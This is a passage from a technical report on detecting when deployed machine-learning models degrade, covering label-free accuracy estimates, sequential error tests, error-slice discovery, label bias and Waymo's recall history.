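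**Confidence thresholds** assume instead that the relationship between the model's confidence and its accuracy stays the same after the data shifts. Garg and colleagues' method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), starts with labelled data from before deployment. If the model is right on 90% of those cases, the engineer finds the confidence level that 90% of them exceed. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of cases above that level. If 78% of this week's predictions exceed it, the estimate is 78%.

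ATC worked well on many image datasets. On newly collected versions of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the best version of ATC misestimated the model's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 points for averaging the model's confidence. But the estimates became much worse when familiar classes contained new kinds of members, such as a breed of dog that was missing from the training data. On one of these datasets the average error was 18 points, which is too large for most decisions about whether to keep a model running. The alternatives did worse on that dataset, with errors of about 29 points or more.

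ATC also fails when a model assigns high confidence to wrong predictions. The controller at the mast still predicts, with the same confidence as before, that the cell can sleep when the load is light on a Saturday afternoon, so the estimated accuracy does not fall.

### Disagreement between alternative models

Many different models can fit the same training data almost equally well, and they mostly agree on familiar inputs. If they give very different answers on new inputs, the training data did not determine the right answers for those inputs, and the deployed model's predictions there may be unreliable. Monitors that track this disagreement assume that it rises when accuracy falls and that the right answer for each input has not changed. They compare different models on the same input and don't check whether one model gives conflicting predictions for similar inputs.

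Detectron, which Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan introduced in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022), searches for this disagreement directly. It trains additional models to agree with the deployed one on the training data and to disagree with it as much as possible on the new data. It raises an alarm if they can disagree far more on the new data than on a fresh sample of familiar data. The operator therefore has to keep the training data available and train new models for each check, which may be impractical if the network is large or the data are confidential patient records.

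In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) replace this training with random sampling. Their method, Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), has three stages.

1. **Train.** A neural network turns each input into a list of features, and a Bayesian last layer turns the features into scores for the classes. An ordinary last layer gives one score per class. The Bayesian layer gives a normal distribution for each score, with a mean and a variance, so that it can express uncertainty. Training rewards a high probability for the right class and penalises distributions that stray far from a standard normal one. To make a prediction, the program averages the class probabilities over many sampled scores and picks the class with the highest average.

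2. **Calibrate.** The program draws m unlabelled cases from familiar data that it did not use for training. For each case it samples a set of scores, converts them into class probabilities and draws one class at random according to those probabilities. This gives m alternative answers, and the disagreement rate is the share of them that differ from the model's own predictions. The program repeats the sampling K times on the same cases and records the highest disagreement rate. It then draws another m cases and starts again, for T rounds in all. Nguyen and colleagues used K = 5,000 and T = 1,000, which gives 1,000 maximum rates for familiar data.

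3. **Deploy.** The program collects m new inputs and calculates their maximum disagreement rate in the same way. If the rate is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the 1,000 familiar ones, it raises an alarm. With α = 0.10, for example, the new rate must reach the top tenth. If nothing has changed, this should happen in about 10% of checks.

The program divides the scores by a number called the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the alternative answers more varied. Nguyen and colleagues needed a higher temperature because answers sampled from the last layer alone mostly agreed with the model.

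A weakness in the sampling limits what D3M can detect. The program draws the answers for each case separately, so a set of 50 answers does not come from one coherent alternative model. The maximum rate mostly reflects how uncertain the model is about the batch as a whole. If the model is confidently wrong on the new inputs, the maximum rate will not rise and ATC's estimate will not fall.

The researchers tested D3M on three benchmarks where accuracy is known to fall. For heart disease, they trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary and tested on patients from Switzerland and Long Beach, California. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs chosen to resemble those in CIFAR-10 as closely as possible. In Camelyon17, the model must find cancer in lymph-node images, and the training and test images come from different hospitals. The table gives the percentage of checks that raised an alarm with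 10, 20 and 50 new cases.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| Tests on the model's class probabilities | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
| Classifier separating old from new inputs | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |

The CIFAR-10.1 results are the best evidence for measuring disagreement. The new photographs look so much like the old ones that a classifier could hardly separate them, yet the deployed model does worse on them. Both disagreement methods detected this in most checks with 50 images. On the heart data, where the patient groups differ more obviously, the simple classifier outperformed both methods with 50 cases.

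D3M needs no training data or further training after deployment, but it generally detected less than Detectron, and its results varied widely between runs. With 20 heart patients, its detection rate was 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With 200 cases, the rate was at least 99% on all three benchmarks.

These figures are probably better than an operator would get. Nguyen and colleagues chose settings, such as the temperature, that gave the highest detection rates on the shifted data, which an operator cannot do before the shift happens. They also counted only runs in which the false alarm rate on familiar data was below 10%, and repeated the experiment until they had ten such runs, though an operator could make the same check before deployment.

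The hospital data provide a better test of false alarms. The records cover more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, and the model predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. The researchers trained it on admissions before 2018, then monitored it in half-year periods through 2021. Its performance barely fell, even though this period included the pandemic. D3M's alarm rate stayed low, while the comparison methods raised more unnecessary alarms.

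To test a harmful shift, they trained another model on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually replaced the test patients with people over 85. Performance dropped sharply, and D3M and the comparison methods all detected the change. This second test does little to show which method is better, because the change was so extreme. Among the younger patients, 0.8% died within 14 days, compared with 7.8% of the oldest.

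The theory behind D3M is weaker than the experiments. Nguyen and colleagues give conditions under which more disagreement implies more errors. One is that the right answers stay the same, which excludes concept drift. Another is that disagreement rises by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one set of inputs. But the inputs on which two models disagree are such a set, so their probability cannot rise by more than the distance. This condition therefore cannot hold when the input distribution has changed, so only the experiments support the link between disagreement and error.

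According to a separate theorem, even an ideal version of D3M fails if the alternative models can disagree with the deployed one as much on familiar inputs as on new ones. The monitor then detects harmful shifts little more often than it raises false alarms. A more accurate deployed model makes this failure less likely, because fewer alternatives can match its accuracy.

### Tracking the errors themselves

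If the operator does get the right answers for some cases, they can count errors instead of estimating them. Checking that count every day would accumulate false alarms, as repeated drift tests do. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore designed a test that keeps the total false alarm rate below a chosen limit however long it runs.

The test first uses labelled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound U on the model's normal error rate. After each new labelled case, it calculates a lower bound L_t on the average error rate since deployment. It raises an alarm when

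L_t > U + ε

where ε is the increase that the operator is willing to tolerate. If U is 9% and ε is 5 percentage points, the alarm sounds once the data show with enough confidence that the live error rate is above 14%.

L_t comes from a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that are all valid together with, say, 97.5% probability. An ordinary confidence bound is valid only at one sample size chosen in advance. If U also has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can detect concept drift. It needs independent cases, errors measured on a scale with fixed limits, and labels that represent the live traffic. At the mast, labels that come only from complaints about slow service would not meet the last requirement.

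The guarantee comes with slower detection, because L_t refers to the average since deployment. Suppose the error rate is 8% for the first 10,000 cases and then jumps to 40%. The average takes about 2,300 more cases to pass 14%, and the lower bound takes longer. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks the same kind of average. Podkopaev and Ramdas offer a second version that starts a new test at every time point and raises an alarm when any of them does. This version reacts faster to late changes, but it only guarantees a long average time between false alarms.

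**Without labels,** the same approach needs a substitute for the errors. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. This can be easier than the original task, because the second model only has to recognise the kinds of input the first handles badly. In one test, an image classifier performed poorly on blond men, and the second model helped detect when more of them appeared in the data.

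The predicted errors are usually too inaccurate to average, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to separate high-error cases from the rest. On labelled data, they look for the threshold that catches the most high-error cases while keeping false discoveries below 20% of the flagged cases. They then use a confidence sequence to track the share of live cases above the threshold. The false alarm guarantee assumes that cases with a high predicted error but a low true error do not become more common after deployment. To detect harm, the second model must also predict high errors for the cases in which the first model has become worse, which it cannot do when the right answers for the same inputs have changed.

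The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts that the researchers created in four datasets, and 11% of its alarms were false. Simply averaging the predicted errors detected 67%, and 41% of those alarms were false. The researchers then trained a model on each US state's 2014 census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and tested it in other states and years. Only 2% of the alarms in this test were false, but the method missed 52% of the harmful shifts, partly because the researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, however small.

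**WATCH** (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses labels to detect harmful changes faster and to suggest a cause. It is a betting test like the one Oda used for inputs, but the bets are on how surprising each right answer is. For each new case, the program measures the gap between the prediction and the right answer, then finds the share of earlier cases with a larger gap. If nothing has changed, this share, p, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p. A run of cases with p = 0.02 would multiply it by 1.48 each time and pass 100 times the original stake after 12 cases. Without a real change, the chance of ever reaching that level is at most 1%.

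An ordinary test of this kind also raises alarms about harmless shifts. To avoid these false alarms, WATCH gives more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs, using the same ratio P_new(x)/P_ref(x) as the accuracy estimates above. A second betting test, which uses only the inputs, determines when this reweighting should start. In an experiment with US medical spending data, where the shift did not make the predictions less reliable, the ordinary test raised an alarm and WATCH did not.

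The two tests together also give a rough diagnosis. If the main test raises an alarm and the input test doesn't, concept drift is the likely cause. If both do, Prinster and colleagues attribute the alarm to a change in the inputs too severe for reweighting. This could be misleading at the stadium, because the correct answers would change just as the new match-evening loads appeared.

On three datasets, WATCH needed on average 116, 190 and 173 cases to detect concept drift, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with the same limit on false alarms. Most of this advantage disappeared in a comparison of versions designed to detect late changes, where WATCH needed 102, 156 and 143 cases and the older method needed 111, 154 and 193. Averaging over the whole period since deployment therefore probably explains much of the large gap in the first comparison. Since publication,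 Prinster and colleagues have corrected their theorem, which left out an assumption about how the data may depend on the past. The correction does not affect the covariate-shift tests in their experiments.

### Do drift and accuracy move together in medical imaging?

Hospitals are a good place to check whether drift means a model is getting worse, because radiologists' reports eventually provide many of the correct labels. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used a classifier for 14 conditions to study 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. The X-rays covered the first wave of COVID-19, which clearly changed both the patient population and the condition of patients' lungs.

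A monitor that combined image features with the classifier's outputs detected the start and end of the wave, with some delay. The classifier's AUROC, averaged over all the conditions, hardly changed. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random patient with a condition higher than a random patient without it.

They then artificially changed the mix of patients. Raising the share of patients aged 18 to 35 by 5% was enough to trigger an alarm, but the share of patients over 65 had to rise by 30%. They could not explain the difference. Detection also depended heavily on sample size. With 4,000 images, the monitor detected a 40% increase in male patients, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. In most of these tests, AUROC again stayed about the same.

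A stable AUROC is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. When Kore and colleagues changed the mix of hospitals, the averaged measures moved by less than 3%, but results for individual conditions varied more. AUROC also depends only on how the classifier ranks patients. If every score rises by the same amount, AUROC stays the same, but more of the healthy patients cross a fixed threshold for further tests.

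Other studies have found drift and falling accuracy together. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the researchers suddenly switched to images from a different equipment manufacturer, age group or hospital department, AUROC fell in every case and their monitor detected drift. These switches are much larger than a gradual change in one hospital's patients, so the two results don't conflict.

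Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) report the most direct recent test in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the internal features of two public chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the last layer ignores, so all 18 outputs stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on the internal features raised an alarm in all six trials, while the same test on the outputs raised none. The test on the internal features had detected a real change that could not have affected any diagnosis.

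Badea and colleagues also altered the images themselves in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them. The monitor of internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the monitor of outputs in 52%. The team then tested which signals could predict the damage to the model's performance, and the results depended on the performance measure. One measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The shift in the average output probabilities predicted the increase in this score with less than half the error of a simple guess based on other alterations, while the internal features did no better than the guess. For losses in AUROC, the internal features gave the best predictions and the output probabilities did worse than guessing.

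Both classifiers fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, and artificial blurring may not affect images the way a new scanner would. The researchers repeated the main experiments with two better classifiers of different designs and again found that internal features could trigger alarms when the outputs had not changed. An error estimator based on Amoukou and colleagues' method predicted the damage poorly, but the estimator explained less than a tenth of the variation in errors, so this was not a fair test of their method.

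Kore and colleagues suggest using a drift alarm to decide when to pay for new labels. This saves money when radiologists have to provide them, but it misses changes that don't show up in the inputs. An operator can check for those by also labelling a small random sample of cases on a fixed schedule and running Podkopaev and Ramdas's test on the labelled cases.

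## When do errors show a bias and not bad luck?

An operator can label a random sample of cases to see which predictions were wrong. Even a model that is working as well as ever will sometimes make several mistakes in a row, so the operator needs a rule for how many mistakes indicate a real problem. The standard rules work when the whole model gets worse, but they can miss a large rise in errors within one group of cases.

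### Watching the overall error rate

The Drift Detection Method, which Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004), keeps a running error rate. After i labelled cases, p is the share that the model got wrong, and s is the standard error of p, roughly the amount by which chance moves it:

s = √(p(1 − p) / i)

The program remembers the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when

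p + s ≥ p_min + 3s_min

In the original design, the program saves cases from the warning onwards and trains a new model on them if the alarm follows.

Suppose the controller at the mast was wrong in 10% of its first 1,000 labelled cases. Then s is 0.0095, and p + s must reach 12.8% for an alarm. If the error rate jumps to 20%, the running rate rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 cases. On average, the warning comes after about 106 more cases and the alarm after about 240. A longer history delays the alarm. With 10,000 earlier cases, the same jump triggers it after about 640 new ones.

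ADWIN, short for "adaptive windowing", avoids this growing delay by discarding old cases. Bifet and Gavaldà, who published it in 2007, keep a window of recent cases and try splitting it at many points into an older part with n₀ cases and a newer part with n₁. If the error rates of the two parts differ by more than ε, the program drops the oldest cases and checks again. The version they suggest for practical use sets

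ε = √((2/m) · σ² · ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) · ln(2n/δ), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n is the number of cases in the window, σ² is the variance of the errors (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), and δ is the approximate upper limit on the chance of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while the error rate is stable and shrinks after the rate changes.

With δ at 5%, ADWIN needs about 670 cases to detect the jump from 10% to 20% after 1,000 earlier cases, but only about 410 after 10,000. It is therefore slower than the Drift Detection Method after 1,000 cases and faster after 10,000. The Drift Detection Method is fast partly because it doesn't adjust for the number of times it checks. It also compares the current error rate with the lowest in its history, which was probably low partly by chance.

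### What the average hides

Now suppose that errors rise from 10% to 40%, but only in a slice that holds 5% of the cases. The new overall error rate is

0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 40% = 11.5%

After 1,000 earlier cases, p + s would climb to about 11.7% and then fall back towards 11.5%. That peak is below both the warning level of 11.9% and the alarm level of 12.8%, so barring an unlucky run, the alarm would not sound. ADWIN would also miss the change, even after 10,000 earlier cases. With that many, the Drift Detection Method would detect it, but only after about 8,100 new cases, roughly 400 of them from the slice.

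Running the method on the slice alone works much better. The slice has only 50 earlier cases, so its alarm level is higher, at 22.7%, but an error rate of 40% still passes that level after about 19 more cases from the slice, or 380 cases overall. However, somebody has to choose the slice in advance.

### Comparing error rates between groups

If the engineer has chosen a slice in advance, a simple calculation shows whether chance could explain its errors. For example, the slice might be the 32 quarter-hours from four Saturday evenings at the stadium. If the controller's usual error rate is 10%, it should get about three of them wrong. The probability of eight or more errors by chance is 1.2%, so that many errors would look like good evidence of a bias.

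As with the drift tests, neighbouring quarter-hours are not independent. If all eight errors came from one match, the engineer has seen one bad evening, not eight separate failures. Counting by evening is safer, as is estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling whole evenings.

Detecting a smaller difference takes many labels. Suppose the error rate is 20% in the slice and 10% elsewhere. The engineer needs about 130 labelled cases from the slice to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level. If the slice holds 5% of the traffic, a random sample would need about 2,600 cases to include that many. Sampling extra cases from the slice requires fewer labels, but the engineer must then give those cases less weight when calculating the overall error rate.

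The type of error matters as well. Let r be the share of quarter-hours that need the cell, v the share of the controller's "on" decisions that are right, and c the share of needed quarter-hours in which it keeps the cell on. Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that these determine how often the controller is wrong when the cell could have slept:

wrong "on" rate = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × c

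Suppose that in two districts, 80% of a controller's "on" decisions are correct (v), and it stays on for 90% of the quarter-hours when the cell is needed (c). If one district needs the cell half the time and the other a fifth of the time, the controller will wrongly stay on in 22.5% of the quiet quarter-hours in the first district and 5.6% in the second. An imperfect controller cannot have the same v, c and wrong "on" rate in both districts if their needs differ. A gap in one error rate is therefore a reason to check the others, but does not by itself show that the model learned to treat a group differently.

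### Searching for slices nobody defined

When the data already have attributes, such as the mast, the weekday and the weather, a program can calculate the error rate for every combination, or slice. The number of slices grows quickly as conditions are added. Twenty yes-or-no attributes give 40 slices with one condition, 760 with two and 9,120 with three. SliceLine, which Sagadeeva and Boehm published in 2021, makes the search efficient by ruling out slices that cannot score highly.

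Photographs often have no useful attributes, so researchers began to look for clusters of errors in feature space. Domino, an influential method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues presented in 2022, computed embeddings with CLIP, a network that gives an image and a matching description similar embeddings. It then looked for clusters of images on which the classifier had made similar mistakes, and described each cluster with the text whose embeddings were closest. In tests on 1,235 models and datasets with known weak slices, Domino identified the slice in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods.

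Domino's descriptions come from CLIP, a separate model, so they may not match the reason the classifier failed. To avoid this, *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses concept bottleneck models. These first predict concepts that people understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then use only those concepts to predict the answer, such as "melanoma".

1. **Find the influential concepts.** For each misclassified case, the program sets one concept at a time to "present" or "absent" and measures how much the model's answer changes. It keeps the concepts with the largest average effect for each true class.
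2. **Group the errors.** The program clusters the misclassified cases by the model's scores for those concepts. The training also encourages members of a group to share both the true concepts and the predicted ones, so that a group reflects one kind of confusion.
3. **Explain each group.** The program changes the concepts again, this time to see which ones would move a case to a different group. The most influential ones become the description.

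A final score ranks groups with consistent mistakes first and penalizes very small groups. Konforti and colleagues report that the method recovered known biases better than earlier methods across several benchmarks. However, it can only use concepts that somebody included, so a bottleneck model with no concept for a stadium could not reveal that match evenings were the problem.

Many errors can share a concept without the error rate for that concept being unusually high. CB-SLICE forms its groups from misclassified cases alone, so an engineer still has to count the correct predictions with the same concepts before concluding that a group shows bias. If images with dark skin make up 30% of the errors and also 30% of all images, the classifier's error rate is the same on them as on the rest.

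*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses correct predictions as well as errors from the start. The method searches for failures in object detection, the task of finding objects such as bicycles and cars in an image. A language model generates conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle at night", and a second model that handles both images and text scores how well each object fits each condition. The method keeps a condition if errors become more common as the score rises.

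To test this, Zhang and colleagues had experts define 42 weak slices in about 12,000 images, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. For object detection, an average of 73% of the new method's ten top-ranked items for a slice were correct, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. Live data would probably be harder, because they had replaced every benchmark prediction outside the defined slices with the right answer, which removed the scattered errors that could produce false patterns.

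### Why a search finds patterns that aren't there

Testing more slices produces more false findings, just as testing more features produces more false alarms. If an engineer looks at 50 separate slices of 32 quarter-hours each, the chance that at least one has eight or more errors is 44%, compared with 1.2% for a single slice. Testing all 9,920 slices from the twenty attributes at the 5% level would produce about 500 false findings on average, even if the model had no bias.

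The corrections used for drift tests also work here. With a Bonferroni correction for 50 slices, a slice would need ten errors out of 32 instead of eight. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose another approach, JANUS, which estimates from the data how large a difference chance can produce.

JANUS starts with a fixed list of yes-or-no properties and splits the labelled cases into a discovery set and a held-out set. For each property, it calculates the difference in error rate between the cases that have it and those that don't. It then creates decoys by shuffling the yes and no labels among the discovery cases, which breaks any real connection with the errors. At a given threshold, the estimated share of false findings is

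(L/K) × D / R

where L is the number of real properties, K the number of decoys, and R and D the numbers of each that pass. With ten properties and 200 decoys, for example, six real passes and four decoy passes give (10/200) × 4/6, or about 3%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It then confirms a property only if the held-out cases show a difference in the same direction of at least ten percentage points.

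The researchers tested JANUS on 160 questions that asked a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model got 58 wrong. Its error rate was 65% when the code was three lookups away from the project name and 7.5% when it was one lookup away. JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others, four of which were combinations that included the long lookup. The difference for long lookups shrank from 67 points in the discovery set to 48 in the held-out set, which often happens when a search picks out the largest differences.

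To measure false findings, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real patterns remained. They compared JANUS with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on this audit and two sets of public questions. The table gives the percentage of shuffled audits with at least one finding.

| Questions | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini–Hochberg, after held-out check | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS, after held-out check |
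|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4 | 1.4 | 11.0 | 3.3 |
| MuSiQue | 6.6 | 1.6 | 9.9 | 2.6 |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 23.0 | 8.5 |

The held-out check removed most of the false findings for both methods. JANUS's decoys offered no clear advantage over the standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which confirmed the same six patterns in the real data at the same 10% setting, with fewer false findings. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 cut JANUS's false findings from 8.4% to 3.7%, still above the rate for Benjamini–Hochberg. An engineer could therefore use Benjamini–Hochberg and put the effort into a good held-out set.

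Neither method found any patterns in the two public question sets, but the samples were too small to rule them out. In simulations of the three audits, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 15 percentage points only 4% to 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for JANUS to confirm it 80% of the time. With so little data, a result of "no confirmed bias" is almost no evidence against a moderate bias.

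A deployed system keeps receiving new cases, so an engineer who finds a suspicious slice in October can write down its definition and test it on November's cases. Changing the definition after looking at November's cases would make them part of the search, and the engineer would then need another month of data to test the new definition.

### When the labels have the same bias

Even careful testing will not reveal a bias that is also in the labels. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied software that US hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the next year, as a stand-in for how much care the patient would need. At the hospital they studied, patients with scores in the top 3% were automatically considered for the extra care.

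The software underestimated how ill Black patients were compared with white patients. The researchers counted illnesses and found that Black patients at the cut-off for automatic selection had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Comparing costs did not reveal this bias, because Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. About $1,800 less a year was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software had learned this difference and treated lower spending as a sign of better health.

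The researchers estimated that removing the gap in health at equal scores would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Working with the manufacturer, they found that having the model predict a combination of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because the model was already predicting its label well.

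Monitoring error rates by race would not have exposed this problem as long as "error" meant a wrong prediction of cost. A second measure of the outcome, which the model had not been trained to predict, exposed it. Other labels may be missing because of the model's own decisions, as with the sleeping cell.

### Waymo's school buses and closed lanes

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, provides an unusually well-documented example of errors concentrated in particular situations. In its recall filings to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, Waymo explains when it noticed each pattern and what it did.

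The first pattern involved school buses, which US drivers must generally stop for when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars already had features to stop them blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, some cars stopped for a school bus but then drove on because the software wrongly determined that they were in its way.

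The first event that Waymo later linked to this fault happened on 22 September, and the company found it through its own monitoring. In October, its engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and identified the cause. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November to prioritize staying stopped for a school bus, and decided in December to issue a recall. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

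People outside the company had noticed too. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the agency opened its investigation on 17 October after a single media report from Atlanta. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought there had probably been other incidents. In an email to Waymo, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, referred to 19 incidents that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented.

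At two million miles a week, the 12 citations amount to about one per 1.2 million miles, far too few to affect an average over all driving. The relevant error rate is the number of violations divided by the number of times a car met a stopped school bus. Counts alone could mislead, because a growing fleet will have more incidents even if the cars drive no worse. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks Waymo how many of these encounters each car had and how the company first learned of each incident.

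The timing is the best evidence that the pattern was not bad luck. According to Waymo, the fault appeared only with the August release, and its engineers traced the mechanism in the software. Since many cars were running the same software, a fault in one car could recur across the fleet in the same situation. Engineers who can reproduce such an error don't need to wait for enough events to pass a statistical test.

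Fixing that mechanism did not end the violations. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes how a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. This error belongs to the same slice of cases as the earlier ones, but a person's mistake was part of the cause, so there was no reason to expect the November update to prevent it.

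In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents came after Waymo said the fix was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replies that it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the period includes the summer holidays and citations only cover recorded violations.

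The second pattern involved freeway construction. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on one day, in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo said the cars may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have put too much weight on avoiding other hazards.

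Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Waymo updated the software on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but that three more cars entered lanes closed for construction on 9 November. Three cars in one place on one day are weak evidence that the error rate had risen, but they show that the update had not removed the fault. California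 barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent fix.

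## What do conflicting predictions for similar inputs reveal?

Conflicting predictions can prove that a model has made mistakes even when nobody knows the right answers. If two inputs must have the same right answer and the model gives them different answers, at least one of its predictions is wrong.

### What a conflict proves

The conflict rate, c, is the share of matched pairs of inputs that receive different outputs. Suppose an engineer arranges 2,000 cases into 1,000 pairs, each of which must share an answer, and the model gives conflicting predictions for 80 pairs. Each conflict contains at least one mistake, so at least 80 of the 2,000 predictions are wrong, or 4%. In general,

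error rate ≥ c/2

Each case must appear in only one pair. If the engineer compared one case with 80 others, a single mistake could produce 80 conflicts. The 4% bound is certain only for these 2,000 predictions. If the pairs are a random sample of live traffic, the true conflict rate could be as low as about 6.4%, which would reduce the bound to 3.2%.

When there are only two possible answers, exactly one prediction in each conflict is wrong, so

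error rate = c/2 + share of pairs in which both predictions are wrong

The conflict rate gives no information about the second term. In the example, the model could be right on all of the other 920 pairs or wrong on all of them, so its error rate could be anything from 4% to 96%.

A conflict also doesn't show which prediction is wrong. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the World Cup. It must also forecast at least a 50% chance of Argentina getting through the group stage. If it doesn't, one of the forecasts is wrong, but either could be. The same applies to a robot's successive plans and to repeated answers from a language model.

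### Errors that cause no conflicts

Conflicting predictions for similar inputs reveal errors that come and go with small changes in the input, but not a consistent bias. For example, a mobile network controller that keeps every cell on all night wastes a great deal of electricity, but it never treats two similar masts differently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how many errors checking for contradictions misses. They gave language models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". A model that accepts both claims contradicts itself. If it accepts only the false one, which the researchers call a flip, nobody can tell the error from a correct answer without knowing which claim is true.

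The researchers studied errors that two models share. In their worked example, both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those pairs both also accept the true one, so the contradictions prove six of the ten shared errors. They also prove that no one can count shared flips, where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, from unlabelled answers alone, because swapping the true and false claims would leave every answer the same.

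They then tested the ordinary answers of 15 models, along with probes, small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. They had trained the probes on both claims in each pair, which encourages consistent answers. On three datasets, contradictions revealed 71% to 85% of the shared errors in the ordinary answers, but only 5% to 39% of those in the probes. Part of this gap came from the models' tendency to say yes to everything, and correcting for it lowered the figure for ordinary answers to between 30% and 78%. The probes also made fewer errors overall. Even so, an operator who trains a model to be consistent can expect its conflict rate to fall faster than its error rate.

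### Testing for a suspected bias

Conflicting predictions can reveal a consistent bias if the inputs in each pair differ only in the attribute that may be causing it. For example, an engineer can take a real loan application, change the applicant's sex and run the model again. If sex should make no difference to the decision, any conflict is an error.

The direction of the conflicts matters as much as their number. Suppose an engineer runs each of 1,000 applications through the model twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and finds 80 conflicts, in which the model approves the man 55 times and the woman 25 times. If neither sex had an advantage, a split this uneven would occur only about once in a thousand tests. A split of 41 to 39 would suggest that the model is unstable near its approval threshold but doesn't favour either sex.

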